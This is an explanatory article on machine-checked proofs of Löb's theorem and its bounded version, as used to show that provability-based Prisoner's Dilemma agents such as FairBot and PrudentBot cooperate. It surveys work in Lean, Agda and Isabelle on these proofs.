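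GL also doesn't represent the length of proofs. □φ holds if there is a proof of any length, but a real program can only search up to some limit. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) illustrates the difference with an agent that cooperates unless it finds a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent defects. The proof that DefectBot defects is longer than ten characters, so with k = 10 the agent cooperates and DefectBot exploits it, while with k = one billion the agent finds the proof and defects. In GL the agent's formula is ¬□¬Q, and the solver returns D at every world, which is right for k = one billion but wrong for k = 10. The output doesn't show at which k the agent's behavior changes.

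Critch and colleagues are also more cautious than Barasz and colleagues about extending the theorems to agents with a length limit. They credit the 2014 paper with a finite procedure for working out matches between physically impossible agents, but say it is unclear to them whether existing results in logic are enough for bounded versions of all the modal agents.

In one online discussion, a reader who had once studied provability logic asked whether anybody had formalised these agents. FairBot's definition mentions FairBot, and the reader wanted to know why adding such an equation to GL would not produce a contradiction. Others replied that programs can refer to their own source code, and one of them linked to MIRI's Haskell repository. The reader did not know Haskell, but said the repository seemed to contain a lot of code and no proofs, so it was probably not what they needed. The reader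 suggested that a GL proof of the following would help: there is an agent f such that, for every agent g, f cooperates with g exactly when g provably cooperates with f.

GL cannot express that sentence because it has no quantifiers over agents, such as "there is an agent" or "for every agent". The proof has to be done in arithmetic, where the diagonal lemma supplies a formula that satisfies FairBot's definition. The Haskell program assumes that such a formula exists.

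## Have the unbounded agents been re-proved in a proof assistant?

The unbounded agents have been partly re-proved in a proof assistant. A Lean library by A. M. Berns contains the modal agents of 2014, and a separate Lean library, Foundation, contains a full formal proof of Löb's theorem for PA. The connection between them, a single checked theorem that starts from the axioms of PA and ends with FairBot or PrudentBot choosing C, is poorly documented. Such a theorem would go further than any solver, because a proof assistant can handle statements about every opponent at once.

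### Berns's library of modal agents

Berns published *Formalized Agent Foundations*, an open-source Lean 4 library, in 2026. According to Duclaux and colleagues, its ModalAgents part formalizes Barasz and colleagues' agents with unbounded provability. It does not include proof lengths or an evaluator, which would run two programs against each other and return their actions. Duclaux and colleagues call it the closest earlier work to their own, which concerns agents with a limit on their proof search. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, another Lean formalisation, also concerns agents with such a limit.

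The missing evaluator matters little, since nobody could run the 2014 agents. A machine-checked version of the solver's world-by-world calculation would be useful, but it would evaluate GL formulas rather than execute the agents.

How much ModalAgents establishes depends on what its □ means, which Duclaux and colleagues do not specify. If □ is only the symbol of GL, the library can prove more reliably than the Haskell program that FairBot's formula comes out as C. The step from GL to PA would still be on paper, so the formal proof of the 2014 claim would be conditional on that step. If □ is the arithmetical formula for provability in PA, and the library derives its properties, the result would be a full formal proof. If the library leaves □ unspecified and lists the derivability conditions as hypotheses, the proof would again be conditional, though a user could remove the condition by proving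 those hypotheses for PA.

The range of opponents also matters. JustBot is safe against every modal agent but not against every program, so "no opponent exploits JustBot" would be a theorem in a library where all agents are modal. The same statement about FairBot would also be correct there, but weaker than the claim in the 2014 paper, which covers opponents of every kind.

Duclaux and colleagues do not name any specific theorem from ModalAgents, and they cite the library only for its modal agents, although the library's title suggests it covers more. To judge the library's results, a reader would need to know how it defines □, what type the opponents have, and which axioms Lean lists for the proofs.

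### An earlier proof in Agda

Ten years earlier, Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benja Fallenstein had proved a version of Löb's theorem in the proof assistant Agda. Their paper, *Löb's Theorem: A functional pearl of dependently typed quining* (2016), proves the theorem for a small typed programming language instead of PA. Types in this language correspond to statements, and a program of a given type corresponds to a proof of that statement. □X is the type of syntax trees for programs of type X. Löb's theorem becomes a way to produce an X from a program that turns any syntax tree for an X into an X.

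The paper gives several encodings of the language. The simplest has Löb's theorem as a primitive, and others derive it from built-in tools for self-reference. Gross and his co-authors interpret the language in Agda to show that these additions cause no contradiction, provided that Agda is consistent. A digression on the Prisoner's Dilemma applies the result to FairBot.

The Agda proof is short because it uses a language with self-reference built in. In PA, most of the work is constructing self-reference from addition and multiplication. The Agda proof therefore supports the pattern of reasoning behind FairBot's cooperation, but it does not check the 2014 theorem, whose agents search for proofs in PA.

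### Löb's theorem for arithmetic

*Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) traces the mechanization of Gödel's theorems back to Shankar's work in 1986. Several later proofs come close to what FairBot needs. O'Connor's proof assumes some of the facts behind the second incompleteness theorem. Paulson's Isabelle proof of that theorem concerns hereditarily finite sets, which are finite sets whose members, members' members, and so on are also finite sets. Popescu and Traytel worked abstractly from a list of properties a provability predicate should have. Bailitis proved Löb's theorem in Isabelle, building on Paulson's work, and also in Rocq.

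Bailitis's Isabelle theorem would apply to a FairBot that searched for proofs about sets. Few logicians would doubt that the result also holds for Peano arithmetic, since such sets and the natural numbers can encode each other, but someone would still have to prove that it does in the proof assistant.

Saitou and Noguchi, who develop Foundation, believe theirs is the first full mechanization of the incompleteness theorems entirely within arithmetic. They removed the last "sorry" from both theorems in September 2024, and report that AI wrote none of the code up to then.

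Much of the difficulty came from nesting. Lean is a formal system, PA is a formal system defined inside Lean, and the proof of D3 requires proving facts about PA proofs within PA itself. Saitou and Noguchi considered it hardly practical to write out those inner proofs step by step, so they used models. A model of a theory is any structure in which the theory's axioms hold. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a sentence that holds in every model of a theory has a proof in that theory. They could therefore take an arbitrary model, reason about its elements much as one reasons about ordinary numbers, and conclude that a formal proof exists. This method doesn't show how long the proof is. The length doesn't matter for an agent with an unlimited search, but it is the central difficulty for Bounded FairBot.

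These are models of IΣ₁, a fragment of PA. PA allows induction for every formula, while IΣ₁ allows it only for formulas of roughly the form "some number passes this mechanical check". The statement that a sentence has a proof takes that form. Saitou and Noguchi prove Löb's theorem for every theory that contains IΣ₁ and has axioms definable by a simple enough formula. This includes PA and PA+1, which is PA with one more axiom.

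Saitou and Noguchi code formulas and proofs using binary digits. A number x is a member of y if digit x of y is 1, counting from the right and starting at zero. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary, so it codes the set {0, 2, 3}. This scheme needs powers of two, but the language of arithmetic has no symbol for powers. Before they could code formulas, they therefore had to define exponentiation from addition and multiplication and prove its basic properties in a theory even weaker than IΣ₁.

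Foundation contains an abstract and a concrete form of Löb's theorem. The abstract form holds for any □ that satisfies D1 to D3, in any theory with a diagonal lemma, so it also applies to the degenerate □ mentioned earlier, which means only "this number is the code of a sentence". The concrete form is about the formula that expresses provability in PA. Saitou and Noguchi construct that formula, prove D1 to D3 and the diagonal lemma for it, and derive the concrete theorem from the abstract one. They also prove that if PA proves □φ, then PA proves φ. This fails for the degenerate □, for which PA proves □⊥ but not ⊥.

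Löb's theorem for PA therefore has a full formal proof. The short Lean theorem about FairBot that assumed Löb's theorem could now use this proof instead, if someone also defined FairBot as a formula of arithmetic.

### From GL to arithmetic

Applying a GL formula to PA means substituting an arithmetical sentence for each variable and reading □ as provability in PA. GL is sound for PA if everything GL proves becomes a theorem of PA under every such substitution. The solver's answers depend on this soundness, which the solver does not check.

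The proof is an induction on the GL derivation. Each axiom or rule of GL has a counterpart in PA:

| In GL | In PA |
|---|---|
| From A, infer □A | D1 |
| □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | D2 |
| □A → □□A | D3 |
| □(□A → A) → □A | Löb's theorem, formalised inside PA |
| Tautologies and modus ponens | PA's ordinary logic |

The fourth row requires the formalised version of Löb's theorem, in which PA itself proves that if □φ → φ is provable, then so is φ. The version stated so far is a theorem about PA that we prove from outside. Saitou and Noguchi prove the formalised version in Lean, already for the weaker theory IΣ₁, and remark that soundness follows from the correspondence in the table. Every case of the induction therefore has a checked proof.

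The solver also relies on its worlds correctly representing what GL proves. Saitou and Noguchi prove in Lean that a formula is provable in GL exactly when it holds at every world of every finite model of the appropriate kind. Maggesi and Perini Brogi had already mechanized this result in HOL Light. The modal part of Saitou and Noguchi's work is in a companion package, FormalizedFormalLogic's *ProvabilityLogic*.

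### Why Solovay's theorem isn't needed

Robert Solovay proved the converse of soundness, that if PA proves every arithmetical version of a formula, then GL proves the formula. Together with soundness, this shows that GL proves exactly the general laws of provability in PA. Saitou and Noguchi mechanized Solovay's theorem in April 2025, apparently for the first time in any proof assistant. The matches between FairBot and PrudentBot don't depend on the theorem.

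When two agents cooperate, soundness is enough. GL derives "both cooperate" from the agents' definitions, so PA proves that they cooperate, and they do.

Defection looks harder, because an agent like FairBot defects when its search finds no proof. When GL does not prove a formula, Solovay's theorem guarantees only that *some* substitution turns it into a sentence that PA does not prove. A match is about one particular substitution, so the theorem does not show that PA fails to prove the sentence for that match. For instance, GL does not prove the bare variable p, but PA does prove p when it stands for "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

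Defection instead follows from the equations of the match. By soundness, PA proves that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if and only if □⊥ holds. Since PA is consistent, □⊥ is false, so FairBot defects. In the same way, PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot if and only if □□⊥ holds, and it defects because □□⊥ is also false.

Another logic due to Solovay, now known as S, shows exactly which extra premises a match needs. S consists of GL plus every formula of the form □A → A, but without the rule that turns A into □A. Saitou and Noguchi prove in Lean that S derives a formula A exactly when GL derives A from finitely many premises: the implication □B → B for each □B that occurs in A. For PrudentBot against CooperateBot, A is ¬□□⊥, and the premises are

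- □□⊥ → □⊥
- □⊥ → ⊥

Together these give ¬□□⊥. Both premises follow from another theorem in Foundation, which states that PA is Σ₁-sound: whenever PA proves a sentence of the form "some number passes this mechanical check", such a number exists. Both □⊥ and ⊥ are sentences of this kind, or equivalent to one, so either would be true if PA proved it. The same reasoning shows that PA+1, PA+2 and so on are consistent, which covers every consistency statement that a match can require.

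A proof of PA's consistency in Lean only moves the trust from PA to Lean, and trusting Lean already involves accepting far more than PA's consistency. Reservoir's list of Foundation's results includes the consistency of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, relative to Lean's type theory, and ZFC is much stronger than PA.

By the same Lean theorem, S derives a formula exactly when the formula holds from some point onward on certain infinite chains of worlds. The solver's stopping rule uses nearly the same condition, so a theorem close to the folk theorem behind that rule now has a machine-checked proof.

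### Giving FairBot a formula

GL can be used to reason from FairBot's definition, but not to prove that an agent with this definition exists, which is what the reader in the online discussion wanted proved. The ordinary diagonal lemma isn't quite enough either, because it supplies a sentence, and FairBot has to be a formula with a free variable for the opponent's code.

Saitou and Noguchi prove a version of the lemma that fits, as a step towards Solovay's theorem. Write ⌜F⌝ for the code of F. For every formula θ(x, y) there is a formula F(y) such that

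PA ⊢ ∀y (F(y) ↔ θ(⌜F⌝, y)).

Let sub(y, x) be the code of the sentence that results from putting the number x into the blank of the formula with code y. For θ(x, y), take "PA proves the sentence with code sub(y, x)". The rest is short:

1. The lemma gives a formula FB such that PA ⊢ ∀y (FB(y) ↔ "PA proves the sentence with code sub(y, ⌜FB⌝)").
2. Let X be any formula with one blank. PA can calculate that sub(⌜X⌝, ⌜FB⌝) is the code of the sentence X(⌜FB⌝), so PA ⊢ FB(⌜X⌝) ↔ □X(⌜FB⌝).
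3. With FB itself as the opponent, this becomes PA ⊢ FB(⌜FB⌝) ↔ □FB(⌜FB⌝).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ FB(⌜FB⌝).

Step 2 is the statement the reader was looking for. "Any formula with one blank" includes non-modal agents such as CliqueBot, whose formula compares the opponent's code with its own.

FairBot's safety against all these opponents has a short proof. If FB(⌜X⌝) is true, then PA proves X(⌜FB⌝). The natural numbers satisfy PA's axioms, so X(⌜FB⌝) is true and X cooperates. Σ₁-soundness would not be enough, because an opponent's formula can have any form. In Lean, one theorem quantifying over X covers every opponent, whereas a solver would need a separate run for each and could not represent most of them.

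Formalizing PrudentBot also requires handling negation, because its DefectBot test looks for a proof in PA+1 that the opponent does *not* cooperate with DefectBot. Its definition therefore has to convert the code of a sentence into the code of the sentence's negation. Saitou and Noguchi found such a function awkward to fit into their abstract account of provability, so they introduced a separate predicate, "T refutes the sentence with code x", and also constructed it for concrete theories. PrudentBot's test can use this predicate with PA+1 as T.

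The match against FairBot also involves two theories at once, which the abstract account allows. In its version of D1, one theory has the proof and another theory proves that the proof exists. Write DB for DefectBot's formula and PB for PrudentBot's. The argument then runs as follows:

1. PA proves FB(⌜DB⌝) ↔ □⊥, because DB is false of every opponent.
2. PA+1 has ¬□⊥ as an axiom, so it proves ¬FB(⌜DB⌝).
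3. By D1, PA proves that PA+1 proves ¬FB(⌜DB⌝). PrudentBot's DefectBot test therefore succeeds, and PA can prove that it does.
4. What remains of PrudentBot's definition is PB(⌜FB⌝) ↔ □FB(⌜PB⌝). FairBot's definition gives FB(⌜PB⌝) ↔ □PB(⌜FB⌝).
5. Löb's theorem, applied to the conjunction of the two actions, shows that both agents cooperate.

This argument doesn't use GL. For one or two matches, working directly in arithmetic is easier than proving a modal formula and translating it. GL becomes worthwhile for general theorems, such as the one about rank-0 agents that cooperate with FairBot, whose proof relies mainly on the modal fixed-point theorem. Saitou and Noguchi note that this theorem, too, follows easily from one of their formal systems for GL.

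### Which parts have been joined

| Link | Best checked proof |
|---|---|
| Deriving a match result in GL | HOL Light's decision procedure for GL |
| GL derivations correspond to truth at worlds | HOL Light; Lean, by Saitou and Noguchi |
| GL is sound for PA | Lean, by Saitou and Noguchi, for each case of the induction |
| D1 to D3 for PA's own provability formula | Foundation; for finite sets, Paulson's Isabelle proof |
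| Diagonal lemma with a blank for the opponent | Foundation |
| The required consistency statements are true | Foundation |
| Definitions of the 2014 agents | Berns's ModalAgents |

Foundation's proof of Löb's theorem starts from the axioms of arithmetic and includes the coding of formulas, D1 to D3 and the diagonal lemma. None of the main results Reservoir lists for Foundation is about agents. ModalAgents contains the agents, but Duclaux and colleagues do not report whether it connects them to PA's provability formula. The Agda proof extends to FairBot, but for a different language.

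On this evidence, the cautious rating for whatever ModalAgents proves about the 2014 agents is "conditional formal proof", on the condition that its □ behaves like provability in PA. This is milder than assuming Löb's theorem outright, because Foundation contains proofs of the properties that □ would need. If Berns's library already connects □ to provability in PA, each theorem that uses the connection rates as "full formal proof".

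If the results for the unbounded agents haven't been re-proved, the missing work looks modest for FairBot and somewhat larger for PrudentBot. The four steps for FairBot use lemmas already in Foundation, whereas the full formal proof that two copies of Bounded FairBot cooperate is part of a development of about 159,000 lines by Duclaux and colleagues. The bounded theorem is much harder, but its formal proof is better documented.

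## What does the bounded Löb theorem claim, and how does its paper proof go?

The unbounded FairBot of 2014 never defects, because its search never ends when there is no proof to find. Limiting the proof length makes the search end, but the agents may then fail to cooperate. Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof of mutual cooperation exists, but not that it is short enough for the agents to find.

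In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) argued that the Löbian proof fits within the length limit once that limit is large enough, given some conditions on the proof system. The journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019), pairs this result with a theorem about cooperation between agents with different source code.

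### An agent with a budget

In outline, Bounded FairBot is this program:

```
def FairBot_k(opponent):
    search the proofs of at most k characters for one that
        opponent(FairBot_k) = C
    if the search succeeds: return C
    else: return D
```

Critch measures proof length in characters instead of lines because a single line can be too long to fit on any computer. Critch and colleagues later called the agent DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot. If k is very small, the agent defects even against CooperateBot, because no proof fits within k characters.

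Self-play raises the same worry about an endless regress as it did for the unbounded FairBot. Critch and colleagues discuss the usual ways of resolving it, using the mirror-image agent that defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Working up from smaller limits doesn't help, because an agent with limit k never consults an agent with a lower one. C and D can't both be right, because the programs are deterministic and have to return something. Most people end up picturing a stack overflow. By that reasoning, FairBot could cooperate only by proving that its copy proves that FairBot proves, and so on, which no finite proof could contain. Both searches should therefore run out, and both copies should defect.

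That answer is wrong for large k. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty the same question over several talks, and around 95% predicted defection after about five minutes of discussion in small groups.

S, the proof system that the agents use, can prove a general statement about every k and then apply it to a particular k, so a proof about a search doesn't have to repeat the search. In such a proof, only the numeral for k grows, and even when k is 10^100, that numeral has only 333 binary digits.

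### The statement

Let p(k) be a formula with one free variable, such as "two copies of Bounded FairBot with limit k cooperate". Let f be a computable function that gives a length limit for each k. The theorem is:

If S ⊢ ∀k (□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)), then there is a threshold k̂ such that S ⊢ ∀k > k̂, p(k).

The premise is that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. The theorem also requires f to grow fast enough that, for any constants b and c, f(k) exceeds b·E(c·lg k) for all sufficiently large k. Here lg k is the base-2 logarithm of k, roughly the number of binary digits in k, and E(n) is the "proof expansion function", a bound on how many characters S needs to verify an n-character proof.

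The variable k is essential. For a fixed limit, such as a million characters, S can prove □_1000000 φ → φ for every sentence φ, even a false one, by checking every string within the limit. If one of them proves φ, S proves φ too, and if none does, S can prove that the search fails. A version of Löb's theorem for a fixed limit would therefore let S prove everything. The premise above avoids this because it requires one proof that works for all k.

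The growth condition also excludes counterexamples. Suppose a proof must end with its conclusion written out in full, and let p(k) be the false statement k < 0. Any proof of p(k) then contains the numeral for k, so it has more than ½·lg k characters. With f(k) = ½·lg k, S can prove the premise because no proof of p(k) is that short, yet the conclusion is false. In their restatement of the theorem, Critch and colleagues require only that f(k) exceed *some* positive multiple of lg k, which is too weak for the proof below. This doesn't affect their own results, which use only f(k) = k and f(k) = ⌊k/2⌋.

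### The proof, with its costs

The proof follows the twelve lines of the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem and tracks lengths throughout. It uses four rules, three of which are the derivability conditions D1 to D3 with lengths attached. C and c are constants.

- **Bounded necessitation (D1).** If S proves φ in n characters, then S proves □_n φ in at most E(n) characters.
- **Implication distribution (D2).** S proves □_a(φ → χ) → (□_b φ → □_(a+b+c) χ).
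- **Bounded inner necessitation (D3).** S proves □_n φ → □_E(n) □_n φ.
- **Quantifier distribution.** If S proves ∀k φ(k) in n characters, then S proves ∀k □_(C+2n+lg k) φ(k).

Quantifier distribution turns a general proof into a proof about one particular k. One introduces an abbreviation for φ in the general proof and applies it to the numeral for k. The numeral adds lg k characters, and the abbreviation at most doubles the proof's previous length.

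The proof also needs two intermediate lengths, g(k) and h(k), with g(k) well above lg k, h(k) well above E(g(k)), and f(k) well above h(k). If f(k) = k and E is linear, g(k) = √k and h(k) = k^(3/4) meet these conditions.

The diagonal lemma then gives a formula ψ(k) that amounts to "if S can prove this sentence in g(k) characters, then p(k)". In the table, f is short for f(k), and likewise for g, h, p and ψ. L stands for any length up to a constant times lg k. Each line holds for all sufficiently large k.

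| Line | S proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□_g ψ → p) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □_L (ψ → (□_g ψ → p)) | line 1, D1, quantifier distribution |
| 3 | □_g ψ → □_(g+L) (□_g ψ → p) | line 2, D2 |
| 4 | □_g ψ → (□_h □_g ψ → □_(g+h+L) p) | line 3, D2 |
| 5 | □_g ψ → □_h □_g ψ | D3, since E(g) is below h |
| 6 | □_g ψ → □_f p | lines 4 and 5, since g + h + L is below f |
| 7 | □_f p → p | the premise |
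| 8 | □_g ψ → p | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | ψ | line 8 and half of line 1 |
| 10 | □_L ψ | line 9, D1, quantifier distribution |
| 11 | □_g ψ | line 10, since L is below g |
| 12 | p | lines 8 and 11 |

There is a threshold because lines 5, 6 and 11 each hold only from some k onwards. It may be large because of line 11. If proving line 9 for all large k takes N characters in S, then ψ(k) has a proof of about 2N + lg k characters, and g(k) has to be at least that. With g(k) equal to the square root of k, k must exceed 4N², which is four trillion if N is a million. When E is linear, g(k) can instead be a fixed fraction of k, which reduces the threshold to a constant multiple of N. Critch doesn't estimate N. Levine lists the size of the threshold as an open problem and suggests, as a first experiment, running bounded proof search on two given agents in a weak proof system and recording the smallest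 k at which they cooperate.

Line 6 also needs S to *prove* that g + h + L is below f, but the 2016 statement requires only that this be true. Without that condition, the proof can fail for artificial choices of f. For example, let f(k) be k if S has no proof of a contradiction with at most k characters, and 0 otherwise. A program can compute f by checking finitely many strings. If S is consistent, f(k) is k for every k, so f meets the growth condition whenever k does.

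Let p(k) be the contradiction ⊥ for every k. S can prove that ⊥ has no proof of at most f(k) characters, because either ⊥ has no proof of at most k characters, or f(k) is 0 and no proof is that short. S therefore proves the premise, and the theorem as stated would make S inconsistent. The proof breaks at line 6 because S cannot prove that f grows, which would amount to proving its own consistency. The requirement that S can prove this growth is probably the "internal domination" that Levine mentions as a condition of Critch's theorem. Bounded FairBot avoids this problem because its f(k) is k, and S can easily prove how fast that grows.

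### When checking is too expensive

Every line in the table takes little work except line 5, where S has to verify a proof of g(k) characters. The table below compares three possibilities for how much work verification takes. Since g(k) has to exceed lg k by a wide margin, the middle column shows the work needed to verify a proof of c·lg k characters.

| Cost of verifying n characters | Cost for c·lg k characters | Is a limit of k enough? |
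|---|---|---|
| a constant times n | a constant times lg k | Yes |
| n³ | c³·(lg k)³ | Yes |
| 2ⁿ | k^c | No |

In the exponential case, line 11 still requires g(k) to be at least 2N + lg k. Verifying a proof of that length would take 2^(2N)·k characters, which exceeds Bounded FairBot's limit however large k is, so the step from line 5 to line 6 fails. This proof that the two copies cooperate would then fail, though they might still cooperate. Even in the exponential case, the theorem would cover a FairBot that searched proofs of up to 2^k characters, because the numeral k in its code would stay short while its limit grew exponentially.

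### What the proof system has to provide

Critch and colleagues list four assumptions about S:

- (a) S can express every computable function.
- (b) S can write the number k in a constant times lg k characters.
- (c) S allows a proof to introduce abbreviations and expand them later.
- (d) There is a constant e* such that, for any proof of k characters, S has a proof of at most e*·k characters that checks it and confirms that it is valid.

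Assumption (a) is a textbook theorem for PA. Assumptions (b) and (c) hold by design, since anyone setting up a proof system can choose its notation, but they still matter. Traditional PA writes 5 as SSSSS0, so writing k would use up an entire budget of k characters. Without abbreviations, c in implication distribution would have to grow with the length of the formulas instead of staying constant.

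Assumption (d) is the substantial one, and the case for it is informal. Critch cites methods for coding sequences and formulas as numbers without using much more space than the originals. He then argues that a checker can verify a modus ponens step by comparing strings, which takes time proportional to their length if the proof records which earlier lines the step uses. Expanding an abbreviation is similar. Critch concludes that linear growth of E "seems reasonable to expect" for real theorem provers. The 2022 paper assumes linearity, on the grounds that one can check realistic formal proofs in linear time.

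This argument is about how long a checker takes to run, whereas assumption (d) is about the length of a proof in S that the checker accepts. Such a proof has to describe the computation. The most obvious way is to write out the contents of memory after every step, which takes about k² characters for k steps with k characters of memory. There may be a shorter way, but neither paper constructs one.

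Even if (d) is true, it isn't quite enough for line 5. It gives a second proof for each actual proof, which is bounded necessitation. Line 5 needs bounded inner necessitation, which requires S itself to prove that every proof has such a second proof. For ordinary provability, going from D1 to D3 already takes a dozen pages of detail, and the bounded version also requires tracking proof lengths. Critch's 2016 definition covers both rules by requiring E to be large enough for them, but it doesn't construct such an E for any particular system.

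The 2022 paper assumes linear overhead, which makes the theorem easier to state, but any polynomial overhead would suffice because it also fits within a limit of k. The 2016 paper already allowed a general E.

### Two copies cooperate

With the theorem in hand, self-cooperation takes only a few lines. Let p(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k" and let f(k) be k.

1. FairBot_k cooperates if there is a proof of p(k) with at most k characters. S can prove this for all k from the agent's code, so S ⊢ ∀k (□_k p(k) → p(k)).
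2. By the bounded Löb theorem, S ⊢ ∀k > k̂, p(k).
3. S proves only true statements, so two copies with the same limit k > k̂ do cooperate.

The agents can find a version of this proof. If step 2 takes M characters, then by quantifier distribution, p(k) has a proof of about 2M + lg k characters for any k above the threshold, which fits within the budget when k is large.

Finding the proof by brute force is impractical. The program in the 2022 paper tries strings in alphabetical order, using Python's 100 printable characters, so a limit of 50 characters means about 10^100 strings. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. Critch and colleagues point out that if the program tried the right proof first, both agents would finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that a version with a more intelligent search could run on an ordinary computer and cooperate with itself.

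The limit f(k) needn't equal the agent's budget. Critch and colleagues also study CIMCIC, an agent that cooperates if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". Turning a proof of mutual cooperation into a proof of that conditional takes a few extra lines, so they set f(k) to ⌊k/2⌋ and leave the other half of the budget for those lines. For large k, CIMCIC cooperates with itself and with Bounded FairBot.

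### Agents with different code

Two agents by different people may have different limits and source code lengths. An agent needs more characters to reason about a longer opponent, so in the general version Critch gives Bounded FairBot a limit of k + G(ℓ) characters, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code and G is an increasing function. Setting G to zero gives the original agent.

An agent A_k is *G-fair* if S proves that A_k cooperates with any opponent whose cooperation with A_k has a proof within that budget. This doesn't restrict how the agent is written, or what it does when it finds no proof. The robust cooperation theorem has three conditions:

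- E(c·lg k) grows more slowly than k, for every constant c.
- f is a function that grows faster than every E(c·lg k) but more slowly than k.
- G(ℓ) is greater than 6·f(2^ℓ) for every ℓ.

Under these conditions, for any two G-fair agents A and B there is a threshold r such that A_m and B_n cooperate with each other whenever m and n both exceed r.

The third condition is less demanding than the 2^ℓ makes it look, because an agent's code has to contain its parameter k and is therefore at least lg k characters long. A G that meets the condition thus adds more than 6·f(k) characters to the budget of any agent that plays against it. If verification scales linearly, f(k) = (lg k)² and G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² work, which gives an agent seven million extra characters against an opponent with 1,000 characters of code. If it scales cubically, f has to grow faster than (lg k)³. Choosing (lg k)⁴ raises the extra budget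 to seven trillion characters, so the scaling of verification still affects how much searching the agents must do, even where it doesn't affect whether they eventually cooperate.

Let p(k) be the statement "A_m and B_n cooperate with each other for all m and n above k", and suppose that p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Applying quantifier distribution twice, once for m and once for n, gives a proof that A_m and B_n cooperate for a particular m and n above k. This proof has at most 3C + 4f(k) + 2·lg m + lg n characters. For large m and n this is within both agents' budgets, so by G-fairness they do cooperate. This establishes the premise □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), and the bounded Löb theorem then gives p(k) for all sufficiently large k. One step needs tightening, because Critch states quantifier distribution for statements already proved in S, but this argument applies it inside S to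 a proof that is only assumed to exist. The same construction should work there, although Critch doesn't say so.

An agent is G-fair if a proof of its opponent's cooperation is enough to make it cooperate. CooperateBot is trivially G-fair, so the theorem covers agents that anyone can exploit as well as careful ones. PrudentBot is not G-fair, because it defects against CooperateBot even though CooperateBot's cooperation is easy to prove.

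## Has the bounded Löb theorem been machine-checked?

A bounded Löb theorem has been machine-checked, but only for one proof system. In a November 2026 preprint, Duclaux and colleagues report a full Lean proof of that theorem and of the result that two copies of Bounded FairBot cooperate. Critch's published theorem is more general, and nobody appears to have machine-checked it in that form.

### A proof system with nothing left open

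Where Critch left the proof system open, Duclaux and colleagues define a single one, S, and prove everything they need about it.

The language of S is that of arithmetic plus two constants, c_C and c_D, which stand for the actions. Its axioms are those of PA and an "action axiom":

(c_C = 0 ∧ c_D = 1) ∨ (c_C = 1 ∧ c_D = 0).

The two constants therefore stand for 0 and 1, but S does not determine which is which. Löb's theorem does not depend on this ambiguity, but one of the match results below does.

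A proof in S is a tree of *sequents*. Each sequent is a finite set of formulas, read as the claim that at least one of them holds, and follows by a logical rule from the sequents directly above it. The length of a proof is the total number of symbols in its sequents, plus one for each sequent, plus the number of symbols in each term that the proof uses as a witness for an existential statement. For example, a tree of three sequents with 4, 4 and 9 symbols, and no witnesses, has length 5 + 5 + 10 = 20.

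Counting witnesses toward proof length ensures that only finitely many proofs have length at most k. The rules allow a step from φ to ∃x φ even when x doesn't occur in φ, and any term can then serve as the witness without changing the sequents. If witnesses didn't count, infinitely many proofs could have the same length, and Bounded FairBot's search might never end.

A proof in S is also at least as long as the sentence it proves, so Bounded FairBot can cooperate only if k is at least the length of the sentence "my opponent cooperates with me". That sentence is unlikely to be short, since it contains the arithmetical definition of running a program.

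S uses binary numerals, so writing k takes only about lg k symbols. The formula □_k φ means that some number below B(k) codes a proof of φ with length at most k. B(k) is an explicit upper bound on the codes of such proofs, so □_k φ is a statement about a finite search.

A limit of k symbols in S differs from a limit of k characters in the 2016 paper because Critch lets a proof introduce an abbreviation and reuse it, while the length of a proof in S includes every sequent written out in full. Thresholds in the two settings are therefore not directly comparable.

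### Programs as data

Each agent in the Lean library is a term in a small programming language with ten constructors, rather than arbitrary code. One constructor returns a fixed action, another searches for a proof and continues in one of two ways depending on the result, and another simulates a program. A second small language expresses the statements that an agent can try to prove: that one program plays a given action against another, that two programs are literally identical, that a statement has a proof of length at most k, and negations and implications of these. Bounded FairBot searches for a proof of "my opponent plays C against me". It plays C if it finds one and D if it doesn't.

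An evaluator defines what each program plays. Simulations can contain further simulations, so it isn't obvious from a program's structure that evaluating it will end. The evaluator therefore takes a number, called fuel, that limits how far it goes. A program plays an action if some amount of fuel produces that action, and different amounts never produce different actions. For a search, the evaluator checks only whether a short enough proof exists. Duclaux and colleagues find the outcomes of matches by proving theorems about the evaluator, without running it.

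Of the ten definitions in the trusted base, three concern the logic: the language and axioms, the length of a proof, and □_k. One is the evaluator. The other six determine how programs and sentences refer to one another:

- the numbers that code programs,
- the terms that name programs inside sentences,
- the terms that name formulas inside a □,
- templates for statements with open slots,
- the "guard", which is the sentence that a search actually looks for,
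- the substitution that tells a simulated program who is playing.

These six matter even though they look like bookkeeping, because a slight mistake in the guard would make the theorems about a different agent. Duclaux and colleagues restate all ten definitions for the ordinary natural numbers in one file, which they recommend reading first. The compiler keeps the restatements consistent with the originals.

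### The step that took 96,000 lines

The development took about two months and contains about 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Language models from Anthropic's Claude family wrote most of the code.

| Step | Days with commits | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| S, the evaluator, the diagonal lemma, and a conditional bounded Löb theorem | 4 | 23,000 |
| Bounded inner necessitation | 5 | 96,000 |
| Outcomes of matches | 8 | 20,000 |
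| Programs with incomplete information about their opponents | 2 | 14,000 |
| Reorganisation and audit | 5 | 6,000 |

After four days of commits, the bounded Löb theorem still depended on assuming bounded inner necessitation. For S, this means that there is a suitable function P for which

S ⊢ □_ℓ φ(k) → □_P(ℓ) □_ℓ φ(k).

Removing the assumption took about four times as many lines as everything before it.

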